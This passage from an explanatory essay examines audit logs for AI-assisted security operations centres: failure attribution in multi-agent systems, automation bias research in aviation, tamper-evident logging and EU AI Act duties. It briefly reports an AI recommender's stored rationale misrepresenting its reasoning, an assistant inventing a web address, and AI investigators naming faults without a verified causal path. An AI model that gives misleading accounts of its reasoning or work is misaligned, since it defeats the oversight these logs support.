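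A team that compared only paths would miss the 15.3% of runs in which the outcome changed silently, which is more than a quarter of all runs with a changed outcome. Runs with silent changes typically cost no more than clean ones, so an alarm for retries or unusual spending wouldn't catch them either.

The payroll mistake would be silent in this sense. The same five systems run in the same order whether the lookup names a vendor or an attacker, so the distance is zero. Finding the error requires comparing the contents of the log entries.

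Where the paths do differ, the first difference shows where the run changed course, which may be well after the false information entered. Mazhar and colleagues also logged which earlier outputs each new output depended on. They suggest tracing these links back to the origin, but leave that to future work. Like REPA's fault localisation, comparing paths needs a clean run, which a SOC won't have for a live alert.

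### Who should answer for the mistake

Finding the cause doesn't settle who was responsible. Under the Who&When rule, the lookup is at fault because it made the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the point where a later component missed the error, if that component had the job of catching it.

If a company applied the second rule to people, it would blame the analyst who approved closing the case, because they were the last person whose job was to catch mistakes. It would do so even if the analyst saw only a paragraph that omitted the decisive fact. A fair review would need a record of what was on the analyst's screen and what other evidence they could have opened.

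Experts disagree about which component and which step caused a failure. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as part of the problem and collects several expert perspectives on each failure.

A log records what each system wrote and did, but it may not show why. A recommender's stored rationale, like any other displayed reasoning, can misrepresent how it reached its recommendation. AI investigators can have a similar weakness. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites a study of IT operations in which 76.0% of agents named a correct faulty service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the fault to its effects. An auditor who checked only whether the agents named the right service would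 overestimate the quality of their investigations.

Reviewers also know how the case ended, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. Suppose the analyst correctly puts the chance of an attack on the payroll server at 30%. With the earlier threshold of 40%, leaving the server connected is the right decision, but three in ten such decisions will precede a real attack. Reviewing only those three cases will make the policy look reckless. To judge the decision fairly, the reviewer needs the probability and evidence the analyst had at the time, and some of the seven cases that ended well.

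### Does accountability make people check?

A log might improve analysts' decisions even if nobody opens it, because they know that someone could. The main evidence comes from aviation. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people performed a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid and were held accountable for different aspects of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

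Other kinds of accountability may not help. A SOC that judges analysts by how many cases they close per hour gives them a reason to check less. Reviewing a sample of their decisions for accuracy, including decisions to close a case, would be closer to what worked in the experiment.

The effect was weaker among professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias in modern cockpits and found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

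Another reason to keep logs is that people can misremember what they saw. In the same study, Mosier and colleagues report that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An analyst could similarly recall seeing the program's name when it was not shown. An interview might preserve that mistake, but a record of the screen would correct it.

In a later thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment as evidence of better performance but says research on accountability in technological settings is surprisingly scarce. None of these aviation experiments tested whether an audit log changes what a security analyst does. The closest evidence from a SOC is Banstola and colleagues' field study, in which an analyst asked the Companion where a web address had come from and found that it was invented. That analyst could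 question the record during the case and already had a reason to be suspicious.

### Missing, excessive and altered records

An analyst may not have time to read a full log. The Who&When experts spent 27 minutes per failure. At that pace, the payroll analyst would spend all the time that the earlier calculation allowed for investigating a one-hour attack just reading the log. The analyst therefore needs direct links from the recommendation to the few entries that support it, and the engineer can read the full log later.

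Recording less isn't a safe solution. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When could not be reliably attributed from its logs, which contain only outputs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because failures can arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the payroll case, an entry reading "approved" would not show whether the analyst opened the evidence or clicked within two seconds.

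A log may also be false. An attacker who controls the payroll server could delete the line that names the program from its log before the log reader reads it, and the audit log would then accurately record a misleading input. An attacker who gained access to the audit log itself could rewrite it.

A common protection against tampering is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the recalculated fingerprints from that point on won't match the stored ones. The team must keep recent fingerprints somewhere an attacker can't reach, or the attacker could replace them all. This method can reveal later changes, but it can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

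### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the logs must be available for at least six months. If an attacker goes unnoticed for longer than that, the relevant entries may already have been deleted.

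The Act requires more detailed logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, these logs must include the period of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The reference database corresponds to the registry in the payroll log.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. It also says that the people overseeing a system should remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since training about automation bias only partly helped in Skitka's earlier experiment.

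The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

Most SOC tools probably won't have to comply on either date. Annex III includes AI systems that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, but Recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as such. A recital guides the interpretation of the law but is not itself a rule. Annex III could still cover a tool with a second purpose. For example, a tool that also evaluated employees' behaviour at work could fall under the separate entry for employment. The payroll chain only triages alerts, so a company that wants the lookup's query and raw response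 in the log would probably have to require them in its contract with the vendor.
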